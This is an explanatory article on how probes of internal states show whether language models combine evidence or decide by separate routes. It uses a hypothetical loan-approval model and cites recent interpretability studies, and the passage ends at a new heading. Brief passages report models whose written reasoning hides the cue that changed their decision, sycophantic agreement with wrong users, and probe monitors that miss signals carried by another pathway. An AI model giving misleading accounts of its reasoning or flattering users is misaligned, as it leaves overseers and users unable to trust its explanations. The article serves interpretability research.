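# How probes can show whether a neural network combines several internal signals or decides by separate routes

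## Combined signals and separate routes

A neural network usually bases its answer on several pieces of evidence, but the answer alone does not show how the network combined them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, investigate this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen label from a network's internal states. If a probe can tell from the states halfway through a network whether a text mentions missed payments, then that information is still present there in a form that a simple classifier can detect. This does not show that the network uses the information, which is harder to establish. By comparing probes at different points, researchers try to work out whether the network merges its evidence or processes it along separate routes that each influence the answer. Most of this research concerns transformers, the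 architecture behind today's large language models.

Suppose a language model accepts or rejects loan applications, each about a page long. A sentence near the start describes the applicant's employment record as steady or patchy, and one near the end describes the repayment record as clean or marred by missed payments. The rest of the page never changes, and the model answers with one letter, Y or N. Does the decision depend on both records, and if so, where does the network combine them?

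Real experiments come close to this. Each prompt in *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of fairness in loan approval, contains a person's profile and an instruction to answer Y if the person is likely to repay and N if not. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found that a single sentence can change the outcome. When an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points. Its written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to which cues affected its decision, which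 is a good reason to examine its internal states.

### Inside the model

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers works on these vectors in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Nothing gets overwritten, so information persists unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. If $u_{l,t}$ stands for what layer $l$ adds at position $t$, the residual stream after the last layer $L$ is

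$$x_{L,t} = x_{0,t} + u_{1,t} + u_{2,t} + \dots + u_{L,t}$$

where $x_{0,t}$ is the vector the token starts with. A layer and a token position together pick out one place where a researcher can read the internal state, called a site.

Only attention heads move information between positions. A head at a given token takes a weighted average of what it reads at other tokens and writes the result into its own token's residual stream. In models that generate text from left to right, heads cannot read from later tokens. In the loan application, the repayment record comes after the employment sentence, so the residual stream at the employment sentence cannot contain it at any layer. The repayment sentence is the first place where the model could combine the two cues.

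At the last token the model turns its final vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. The decision score is the logit for Y minus the logit for N: above zero the model leans towards accepting, below zero towards rejecting. This last conversion is linear apart from a rescaling step just before it, known as layer normalisation. If we treat the rescaling as a fixed number, the decision score splits into one term for the starting vector and one for each layer:

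$$D = \text{logit}(Y) - \text{logit}(N) \approx d \cdot x_{0,T} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} d \cdot u_{l,T}$$

Here $T$ is the last position and $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that separates Y from N.

### Two kinds of "earlier"

A transformer has two orderings that could stand in for time when evidence builds up: depth, from the first layer to the last, and token position, from the first word to the last. An early probe uses only the first part of a sequence of states, a late probe uses only the last part, and a cumulative probe uses everything up to a chosen point. Each probe can run along either ordering, but a rising curve along one is weak evidence about the other.

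To see why, suppose that at every token in the loan model, a head in layer 10 attends to the earlier text and writes a tally of the cues it finds. The tally grows along the text, from one cue after the employment sentence to two after the repayment sentence. But at any single token, layer 10 writes the whole tally at once, so the signal jumps at that layer instead of building up across layers. Now suppose instead that no token before the last holds more than one cue, and that at the last token layer 10 fetches the employment record and layer 20 fetches the repayment record. The decision score then builds up across layers, although nothing built up along the text.

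In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the two questions separately. Their texts describe objects being moved in and out of numbered boxes, and the model has to say what one box contains at the end. Using probes, they found neither a running inventory across tokens nor step-by-step processing of the changes across layers. The models seemed to gather the relevant information in parallel at the last token.

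The two orderings can also differ within a single experiment. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about family relations with shorter or longer chains of relatives. They tracked the answer through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to intermediate layers. To track information moving between positions, they used patching, which involves copying an internal state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes. In models that they fine-tuned under tight constraints, longer chains made information start moving between tokens in earlier layers, but the logit lens showed plausible answers to the easy puzzles appearing no sooner than answers to the hard ones.

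### Four ways to handle two cues

In running accumulation, the model updates an internal quantity as it processes each new piece of evidence. Say that a steady job puts the tally at +2 after the first sentence. The missed payments then pull it down by 3, and from the repayment sentence onwards the residual stream carries a −1 that the last token only has to look up. The cues have met well before the model has to answer. (The same thing can happen along depth, with successive layers at one token doing the updating, so a claim of running accumulation needs to say which ordering it is about.)

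In late pooling, the employment record stays at its own tokens and the repayment record at its own until a single step combines them when the model produces its answer. A probe on the tokens just after the repayment sentence might find either cue, but it would not find a verdict that reflects both. The box-tracking result of Tang and colleagues looks most like late pooling.

Additive routes have no gathering step, so separate computations each add to the decision score and are combined only in that sum. One route detects the steady job and contributes +2, another detects the missed payments and contributes −3, and neither uses the other's result. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives a more exact definition, developed for models that recall a fact by several mechanisms at once. Several components must each independently raise the logit of the correct answer. They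 must differ in kind, meaning that they favour different sets of possible answers. Their contributions must also reinforce one another on the correct answer, even where a component on its own would rank another answer first. This definition covers routes that agree, but the contributions are added in the same way when routes push the score in opposite directions, as they may in the loan case.

Alternative routes are separate computations, each of which can determine the answer alone. The model may rely on employment for some applications and repayment for others. Or one route may be a backup, used only when the other fails. In both cases, changing one of the cues will not affect the decision on some applications.

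The best-known evidence that one model can hold several routes that are each enough to do a task comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, and each picked the right name every time.

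I don't think the numbers support the conclusion that GPT-2 has a backup route here. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and left the rest of the network running, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though the remainder still contained more than nine-tenths of the second set. A route that works when everything else is turned off does not necessarily take over when another route fails. Chen and colleagues distinguish this case from the true backups in the same model, which are attention heads that earlier work found to stay mostly inactive until someone disables the heads that normally supply the name.

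Real models also mix these arrangements. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, distinguish coalitions, where no single part is enough, from cases where any one of several circuits would be enough. They point out that one task can involve both, with several alternative coalitions that each need all their members. The mixture can also change with the input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions like "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. They found three mechanisms, which use the place in the list, the paired word and a direct pointer to the answer. In a small Google model with lists of twenty, place in the list controlled the answer at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language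 Models* (2026), pooling measurements over examples that rely on different mechanisms can make those mechanisms look like a single circuit. A loan model that alternated between its two routes could therefore look, on average, like one that weighed both cues every time.

### Where the cues meet

Every transformer adds up its layers' outputs, so the decision score is a sum of many contributions in all four arrangements. The sum is therefore no evidence for additive routes, and we have to look at what each term depends on. If layer 15 reads both cues and writes −1, the −1 is one term in the sum, but layer 15 combined the cues before the addition. It is more useful to ask where the signals first meet and whether they interact before the final addition.

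The second of these has a simple test on the output. Run all four versions of the application and compute

$$I = D(\text{steady, clean}) - D(\text{patchy, clean}) - D(\text{steady, missed}) + D(\text{patchy, missed})$$

$I$ measures how much the effect of employment depends on the repayment record. If a steady job raises the score by 2 whether the record is clean or shows missed payments, $I$ is zero. If it raises the score by 2 with a clean record but by 0.5 with missed payments, $I$ is 1.5, which means the cues have interacted somewhere in the network.

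An interaction of zero does not establish that the routes are separate and additive. A running tally that only adds gives the same four scores, even though it combines the cues before the readout. A small non-zero value does not rule out separate routes either, because the rescaling before the readout depends on the size of the whole vector, so a strong contribution from one route can shrink the effect of another. The output can reveal an interaction, but locating where the signals combine requires measurements inside the network.

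Even there, the distinction is not always clear. Suppose one attention head at the last token attends to both sentences. Its output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so Chughtai and colleagues can split its effect on a logit into a part from each source, and they describe heads that in effect make two additive contributions. (They warn that the method can mislead on longer texts, where a model may have moved information to some token in between.) But a head's attention weights always sum to one, so if the missed payments draw more attention, less is left for the job. The cues have then affected each other inside the head, even though its output still splits into two parts. Whether to call this late pooling or a pair of additive routes depends on how strong that competition is and on whether later layers use the combined result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their three mechanisms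 sometimes added to one another and sometimes suppressed one another.

### Monitors and repairs

A monitor that reads only the employment signal will detect nothing unusual in a rejection that came through the repayment route. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a comparable split in probes that detect false answers. For some answers the probe depended on information flowing from the question, and for others on the answer's own text. They sorted the answers by whether blocking attention to the question changed the probe's classification, so the sorting method partly creates the split. But swapping in words from a different question also disturbed the first group much more than the second. Using separate probes for the two groups improved detection modestly over a single probe. On Llama-3-8B, scores (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) rose from 88.7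 to 92.1 on one set of questions and from 70.2 to 74.6 on another.

Repairs can fail for the same reason. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that disabling 400 neurons cut a stereotype classifier's accuracy to 50% without significantly reducing the model's tendency to produce biased text. The paper attributes this to parallel pathways that carried the bias around the disabled neurons. That is plausible, but the classifier may instead have relied on neurons that the model hardly used when writing.

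An intervention's failure to change a behaviour is weak evidence that the network has spare routes to it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of 57 attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages made no measurable difference to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and attributes this to redundant pathways. But setting the same heads to zero cut sycophancy by 61 percentage points, which is hard to explain if other heads can produce the behaviour on their own. The averaged outputs still have a constant effect on the model, which may have been enough to keep it agreeing. Zeroing is also a cruder intervention, so some of the 61-point drop may come from damage to the model.

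## Building early, late and cumulative probes

A probing experiment on the loan model needs a few hundred applications, a label for each one and a choice of internal states to use as the probe's input. The probe is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Training it is routine, and most mistakes happen either before training, when researchers choose the label and the states, or afterwards, when they interpret the score.

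### Three labels

A probe can be trained to predict the cue, the correct answer or the model's own decision, and the same accuracy supports a different conclusion in each case.

A cue label records whether an application mentions missed payments. Cue labels are good for tracing where evidence arrives and how long it lasts, but not for showing that the decision depends on it.

Suppose the prompt tells the model to approve only applicants with a steady job and a clean repayment record. If a probe trained to predict the correct answer succeeds even on applications the model gets wrong, this shows that the state contains enough information to solve the task, but not that the network has solved it. If some numbers in the state encode employment and others encode repayment, a linear probe can add them up and reach the verdict by itself. A rule that approves only applicants who meet exactly one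 of the two conditions prevents this. No weighted sum of two separate cues gives that answer, so a linear probe can find it only if the network has already computed something from both.

To study how the model decides, we have to label each example with the Y or N that the model actually gives. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) applied the same approach to numbers. They gave Llama-2-7B number series to continue and trained probes to predict the model's next number from its states before it had written a digit. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's mean squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.065 for guessing the series average and 0.109 for repeating the last value. However, a probe could also beat these simple baselines by computing its own forecast, if the states encoded the series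 well.

Labels of behaviour are also easy to get wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. They first sorted these outcomes with a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" as signs of correction. Probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, predicted the resulting labels with 99.9% accuracy. But some of the planted text contained such words, so the labels partly reflected which type of error had been planted. When another language model judged the unclear cases instead, the same kind of probe on the same internal states reached only 75.0% accuracy.

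If a model is nearly always right, its decision matches the correct answer on almost every item, so a probe trained to predict one will also predict the other. The items where the two differ are therefore worth collecting.

### Windows and states

The next choice is between layers and tokens, and then how much of the sequence each probe may see. For a loan model with 32 layers, the probes could look like this:

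| Probe | Across layers, at the last token | Across tokens, at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site | Layer 16 only | The last token of the employment sentence |
| Early | Layers 1 to 10 | Everything up to the end of the employment sentence |
| Late | Layers 23 to 32 | Everything from the end of the repayment sentence |
| Cumulative | Layers 0 to *l*, with a new probe for each *l* | Everything up to token *t*, with a new probe for each *t* |

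Layer 0 is the vector each token starts with. The researcher should fix the windows before looking at any scores, because 32 layers contain more than 500 unbroken runs, and some of them will score well by luck. A model with more layers needs different windows, which complicates comparisons between models. The researcher then runs the model once on each application and saves the vectors at the chosen sites.

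Researchers who train probes across layers must also choose which token to read. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, compared probes on the last token with probes on the average of all tokens. The probes were meant to detect whether a short passage implied a concept such as ambition. At layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, before any attention has taken place, the last-token probe scored close to 50%, as expected for a probe that sees a single token without context. The averaged probe scored 87%, because averaging gave it a bag of words from the whole passage. A high score for averaged tokens at an early layer is therefore not evidence that the network has already gathered information from across the passage.

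Averages also blur changes along the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences involved ambition. The output of a probe on the latest token rose and fell with those sentences, but the pattern disappeared when the probe was applied to the running average of all tokens so far.

### Cumulative scoring in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) introduced cumulative scoring across layers in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is an early transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once, in both directions. The researchers wanted to know at which layer a probe could use BERT's states to identify a word's part of speech, the role a phrase plays in the sentence, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing. They kept BERT's weights frozen so that training could not change its states to suit the task. They argued that probing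 one layer at a time would not be enough because the information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it.

Their probe reads a learned mixture of layers. For token $i$ and all layers up to $l$, the mixture is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{l} s_k \, h_i^{(k)}$$

where $h_i^{(k)}$ is the token's state after layer $k$, the weights $s_k$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. Training sets $\gamma$ and the weights together with the rest of the probe. The mixed vector has the same length however many layers go into it, so each extra layer costs the probe only one extra weight.

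Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for every $l$ and scored each one on evaluation data. The differential score is the improvement that comes with layer $l$:

$$\Delta(l) = \text{Score}(l) - \text{Score}(l-1)$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{E}[l] = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \Delta(l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta(l)}$$

Here is an invented example for a network with four layers:

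| Layer *l* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score(*l*) | 60 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Δ(*l*) | – | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| *l* · Δ(*l*) | – | 10 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

The improvements add up to 30 and the bottom row to 55, so the expected layer is 55/30, or about 1.8. This calculation leaves out the 60 points at layer 0, because the probe scored them using only the starting vectors, and the last 10 points, which no probe scored.

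Tenney and colleagues called this a pseudo-expectation. Their score was F1, which combines precision and recall over the whole test set and is not an average over examples, so a rise of 15 points at layer 2 does not mean that 15% of the examples became readable there. The improvements can also be negative, unlike the weights in a true expectation. Scores sometimes dropped in BERT's last one or two layers, which Tenney and colleagues attributed to distracting features that made the probe overfit. If the score in the table fell to 88 at layer 4, the expected layer would drop to 47/28, or about 1.7, even though the scores at the first three layers had not changed.

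In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference. For many tasks, the largest improvements in the probe's score came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought that shallow cues let the probe guess many easy cases early, while harder cases needed later layers. Easy cases therefore lower the expected layer. The mixture weights tended to peak at or just after the last layers that still improved the score, so they are a poor guide to where information first appears.

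Individual items can also depart from the average order. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then switched to an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the thing being smoked. If every item became readable abruptly, but at a different layer, the average curve would still climb smoothly.

Later work has also questioned the layer order. A 2022 study by Niu and colleagues, cited in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), found that such layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics.

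### Late states and late evidence

The main mistake with a late probe is to treat its score as a measure of late evidence. A late state contains much of the earlier information, because the residual stream carries it up through the layers and attention heads can copy it to later tokens. Suppose the loan model ignores the repayment record and decides on employment alone. A probe that reads only the last token could still predict every decision, and a careless researcher would conclude that the model decides on what it read last.

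Early probes across tokens are safer in one respect, since the states at the employment sentence cannot contain a repayment record that comes later. But applicants with steady jobs probably tend to have clean records too, and a probe can use that correlation. If 160 of 400 applications show a steady job and a clean record, 160 show patchy work and missed payments, and 40 show each of the other two combinations, a probe at the employment sentence could predict the repayment record with 80% accuracy before the model has read it.

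The remedy is a two-by-two design, which varies the early and the late cue independently. The researcher writes every application in all four versions, so that there are 100 of each type. Employment now predicts repayment only at chance, and a probe that does better at the employment sentence has exposed a flaw in the data. At the last token, separate probes for employment and repayment show which of the two cues the late state carries. To isolate the late cue, the researcher compares applications with the same employment record and different repayment records. Any difference between their late states must come from the repayment sentence, because the rest of the text is identical. (Whether the late state improves on a prediction from the early one is a further question, which researchers answer with the conditional gain, the drop in prediction loss when the late state is added.)

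Swapping the two sentences in half of the applications also helps. Otherwise repayment is always the late cue, and a strong effect could come either from its position or from the weight the model gives repayment wherever it appears.

Researchers cannot balance the model's own decisions by design. If the model approves all 100 applicants with a steady job and a clean record, that group gives a decision probe no rejections to learn from. Borderline applications, where changing one cue sometimes flips the decision, are more useful.

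Jia and Mu had to untangle two factors in the same way, although theirs were the type of error and the difficulty of the task. At first they had planted numerical errors only in easy school maths problems. The model mostly ignored these errors, which could have been due to the type of error or to the easy problems. They then ran the missing combinations and measured how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer:

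| | Easy maths | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the rate by 60.6 percentage points for numerical errors but by 12.1 for verbal ones. Testing only numerical errors on easy problems and verbal errors on hard ones would have given rates of 3.9% and 18.6%, with no way to separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type.

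### Testing on held-out groups

The four versions of an application share a name, an address and almost a page of text. If three of them are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, a decision probe can do well by recognising the applicant. Grouped cross-validation prevents this. The researcher divides the original applications into, for example, five groups, keeping all versions of each application together. The researcher then trains the probe on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every group has been the test set.

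Jia and Mu had up to 15 continuations of the same question, so they kept each question's continuations together when splitting the data. Ignoring this grouping changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but they couldn't have known that in advance. Piskorz and colleagues cut many stretches from each generated series and split them at random, so overlapping stretches of one series could end up on both sides of the split. Their reported error of 0.015 may therefore be somewhat too low.

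A researcher also has to use only the training groups for any other step fitted to the data, such as compressing it or choosing the best layer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did not follow this rule in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They trained probes to tell whether a passage was likely to have been in a model's training data. They ran the model with and without the passage in its prompt, took the difference between the two last-token states at each layer, and reduced each difference to one number by projecting it onto a fixed direction.

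When they used the labels to choose these directions, the AUC rose by 0.024 to 0.144 in three models. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the 100 passages whose labels they used were also among the 250 in the evaluation, so part of the gain may be leakage.

### Random labels and probe size

Researchers often repeat the experiment with random labels to check that the probe isn't learning the task itself. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this, as did Yu and colleagues, and performance fell to chance both times. I think this is weak evidence, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new items, so even a very powerful probe will score at chance. Shuffling can detect leakage, but only if it covers every step that uses labels. Yu and colleagues left the feature extraction unchanged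 when they shuffled, and such a check would miss any leakage through the extracted directions.

In a more demanding check, called a control task, the researcher assigns each employer named in the applications a label by coin toss and uses the same labels in training and testing. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them for new applications has memorised which employer goes with which label. If the probe scores 90% on these labels and 92% on missed payments, the second score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise as much as the information in the network.

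Capacity grows quickly when a cumulative probe concatenates states, or places them end to end. Piskorz and colleagues concatenated the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B, which gave 32,768 numbers per series. With 400 loan applications, a linear probe of that size could almost certainly fit any set of labels in the training data. The cumulative curve might then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the network.

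Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the number of features, so each window needs its own value, chosen within the training groups. Another option is to compress every window to the same size. Jia and Mu concatenated the states at three token positions, 10,752 numbers in all, and reduced them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. One can also add the new layer's states after shuffling them among the applications. The probe then gets the same number of extra features but no new information, so any change in its score comes from size alone.

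Probe size can change which layer looks better. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the states of Llama-3-8B to 80 numbers, the ambition probe scored 82% at layer 1 and 80% at layer 15. With all 4,096 numbers, it scored 81% and 91%. A researcher who used only the small probe would have concluded that the layers in between added nothing.

A poor score can also result from the probe's design. Piskorz and colleagues built a probe that predicts a number's order of magnitude separately from its scaled value. On the same states, this probe's error was 0.0150, compared with 0.0255 for an ordinary small neural network.

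### Combining layers

Averaging the layers keeps the number of features constant, but it loses information. Tenney and colleagues' probe mixes the layers using only positive weights, so unlike a probe on concatenated layers, it cannot subtract layer 10 from layer 20 to isolate what the layers in between have added.

Recent results on whether combining layers helps are mixed. Piskorz and colleagues found that concatenated layers clearly outperformed single layers. Across Yu and colleagues' nine models, a probe given a separate number for each layer reached an average AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.700 for the best single layer and 0.567 for the average of all layers. The comparison with averaging is a little unfair, because each number is a position along an axis of greatest variance whose positive end is arbitrary, so two layers that agree can cancel each other out.

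McGovern and colleagues found little or no benefit from a learned mixture in Llama 3 models. Their probes ranked candidates by similarity, with 1 as a perfect score. For stories with the same underlying moral, the mixture scored 0.35, while single layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35. For parallel phrases in Latin sermons, the mixture scored 0.93, about the same as the best single layers. A baseline that used only the distance between two phrases in the text scored 0.984, better than any probe that used the internal states alone. A baseline of this kind is worth running before crediting the network with anything.

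Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combined information from all tokens and layers to detect toxic prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, simple pooling reached an F1 of 73.5 with about 3,000 trainable parameters, learned weights for tokens and layers reached 80.5 with 100,000, and a probe with its own self-attention reached 84.5 with 35 million. The extra parameters are fine for a low-compute safety filter, which was the paper's goal, but they are a serious problem for finding where the network combines its evidence, because a probe with its own attention can combine the evidence itself.

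A leave-one-layer-out test works in the other direction: it starts with all the layers and measures how far the score falls when the probe loses one. Yu and colleagues ran this test on four models. The most damaging removal, layer 31 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, lowered the AUC by just 0.006. Removing the layer of Qwen2.5-7B that had done best alone raised the AUC by 0.060, from 0.793 to 0.853, and removing layer 16 of Mistral-7B raised it by 0.069. (The paper's main text puts every change below 0.007, which is true only of the losses.)

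Yu and colleagues interpret this as redundant encoding. The small losses fit that reading, since neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and the probe can use one in place of another. I think the gains reflect the probe more than the network. A probe that improves when it loses its best feature was probably overfitting, and with 250 passages the AUC can easily move by a few hundredths by chance. As the paper points out, the test only removes features from the probe and doesn't show whether the network needs the layer, so it isn't evidence of backup routes.

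Cumulative scoring and leave-one-layer-out can also give very different results for the same network. Suppose that layers 10 and 20 contain identical copies of the repayment cue and no other layer has it. The cumulative score rises at layer 10 and stays flat at layer 20. Leaving out either layer has little effect on the score, because the other copy is enough. Later layers may therefore contain the cue even where the cumulative curve is flat, and a layer may contain all of it even if the probe does just as well without that layer.

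## Measuring what later information adds

An early probe and a late probe can reach the same score whether or not the later state contains new information. Suppose a lender has old loan applications, and half of the applicants repaid. The employment record and the past repayment record each point to the right outcome in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent both among people who repaid and among those who didn't. A researcher trains one probe to predict the outcome from the loan model's state at the employment sentence, and another to predict it from a later state. Both reach 80%. The later state may contain only a copy of the employment cue, or it may contain only the repayment cue, which is new. The difference between the two scores is zero in both cases.

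Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a simple repair, which is to let both probes see the earlier state. The researcher trains one probe on the earlier state $B$ and another on $B$ joined to the later state $H$, then compares their losses:

$$\text{gain}(H \mid B) = \text{Loss}(Y \mid B) - \text{Loss}(Y \mid B, H)$$

$Y$ is the label. The loss is the cross-entropy in bits on held-out examples, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. A probe that always assigns 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit.

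### A gain that accuracy misses

In the loan example, the best probe on $B$ assigns 80% probability to the outcome the employment record indicates. Its loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits, so the employment cue supplies 0.28 bits. The two cues are both right in 64% of applications and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. In the other 32% they disagree, and a probe on both cues can only assign 50% to each outcome. Its overall loss is 0.54 bits, so the two cues together supply 0.46 bits, which is 0.18 more than the employment cue alone.

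Accuracy stays at 80%, because the probe is right in 94% of the cases where the cues agree and in half of the rest. The repayment cue never improves the probe's guess, since it either confirms the employment cue or produces a tie. But it does separate the applications where the guess is probably right from those where it is no better than chance. A researcher who plots only accuracy would miss this and conclude that the later state added nothing.

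It is worth calculating the gain in the other direction too, by starting with the later state and adding the earlier one. The figures below are in bits:

| What the later state contains | $B$ alone | $H$ alone | Both | Gain from adding $H$ | Gain from adding $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the employment cue | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| The repayment cue only | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
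| Both cues | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0 |

If $H$ adds information to $B$ but $B$ adds nothing to $H$, both cues have reached the later site. The network may still represent them separately there, without having combined them into a decision. The gain is also an average over applications, so a further test is needed to distinguish a model that sums its cues from one that alternates between them.

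Hewitt and colleagues developed the method for a case where subtraction misrepresented a network's layers. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, though a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. A layer that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than the plain word vector. Subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information the word vector lacks.

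They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtracting the word vector's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vector faded, while the part that depended on context persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

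Small differences in such results may reflect only estimation error. With perfectly fitted probes, the conditional gain can never be smaller than the subtracted score, because the probe that also receives $B$ can always leave it unused. Yet for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits for the conditional gain and 0.18 for subtraction, so the estimation error there must be at least 0.01 bits. The gain should also never be negative, because the larger probe can leave the added input unused, but a probe with twice as many inputs can overfit and do worse on new examples. Hewitt and colleagues gave both probes inputs of the same length by filling the empty half with zeros. This doesn't prevent overfitting, because weights on zeros have no effect. Shuffling the later states among the applications therefore remains a useful check.

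A gain near zero has several possible explanations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical did not consistently improve when they were given the probability the model assigned to the sentence as well as the hidden states. That could mean that the probability is irrelevant to grammaticality, or that the states already contain it. A follow-up test predicted the probability from the states moderately well, which favours the second explanation. The same test works for early and late states. If $H$ adds nothing to $B$, the next step is to test whether a probe can predict $H$'s cue from $B$.

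### Usable information

The gain depends on which probes the researcher allows. Xu and colleagues made this dependence part of the definition when they introduced usable information in 2020, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several inputs. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of allowed probes, for example all logistic regressions. The loss that remains after seeing a state $R$ is the lowest that any probe in the family can achieve:

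$$\text{Loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid R)\right]$$

The usable information in $R$ is the reduction from the loss without any input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = \text{Loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \text{Loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The conditional gain is the same quantity with $B$ available before and after.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information does not depend on how hard the label is to extract. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because an unlimited probe could decrypt it. For the same reason, deterministic processing cannot increase mutual information, so the processed document cannot reveal more about the topic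 than the original did.

Mutual information is a poor tool for comparing layers. A network's states at layer 10, taken over all tokens, completely determine its states at layer 20, so by this measure layer 20 can never add information about any label to what layer 10 already has. Usable information can still rise, because the layers in between may put the label into a form that a simple probe can read.

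When the probe reads all tokens, a gain between two layers can only come from computation on information that was already there, whereas a gain between two token positions can come from text the model had not yet read at the earlier position. A probe that reads only the last token at two layers can pick up both kinds of gain, because attention brings in information from other tokens while the layers transform it. Repeating the measurement with a small nonlinear probe helps to tell them apart. If the gain shrinks, the earlier state probably contained the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

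The exclusive-or rule shows how large the difference between probe families can be. Suppose the correct answer is Y when exactly one of the two records is good, and all four combinations are equally common. Either record alone leaves the answer at 50%. A linear probe on both does no better, since no weighted sum of the cues gives the answer: logistic regression ends up with zero weights and predicts 50% every time. (A threshold set by hand could get three of the four combinations right, but training on cross-entropy does not lead there.) The usable information, in bits, is:

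| Probe input | Linear probe | Probe that can multiply the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Employment record | 0 | 0 |
| Repayment record | 0 | 0 |
| Both records, stored separately | 0 | 1 |
| A state where the network has computed the answer | 1 | 1 |

If the linear probe's curve stays flat and then rises suddenly, the rise could therefore mark the layer where the network combines the cues, even though both were present much earlier. The more powerful probe's curve rises as soon as both cues are available, whether or not the network ever combines them. The order of the cues also affects how much information is attributed to each. Cumulative scoring with a probe that can multiply the cues attributes the whole bit to whichever cue arrives second, though neither cue provides any information alone.

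### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

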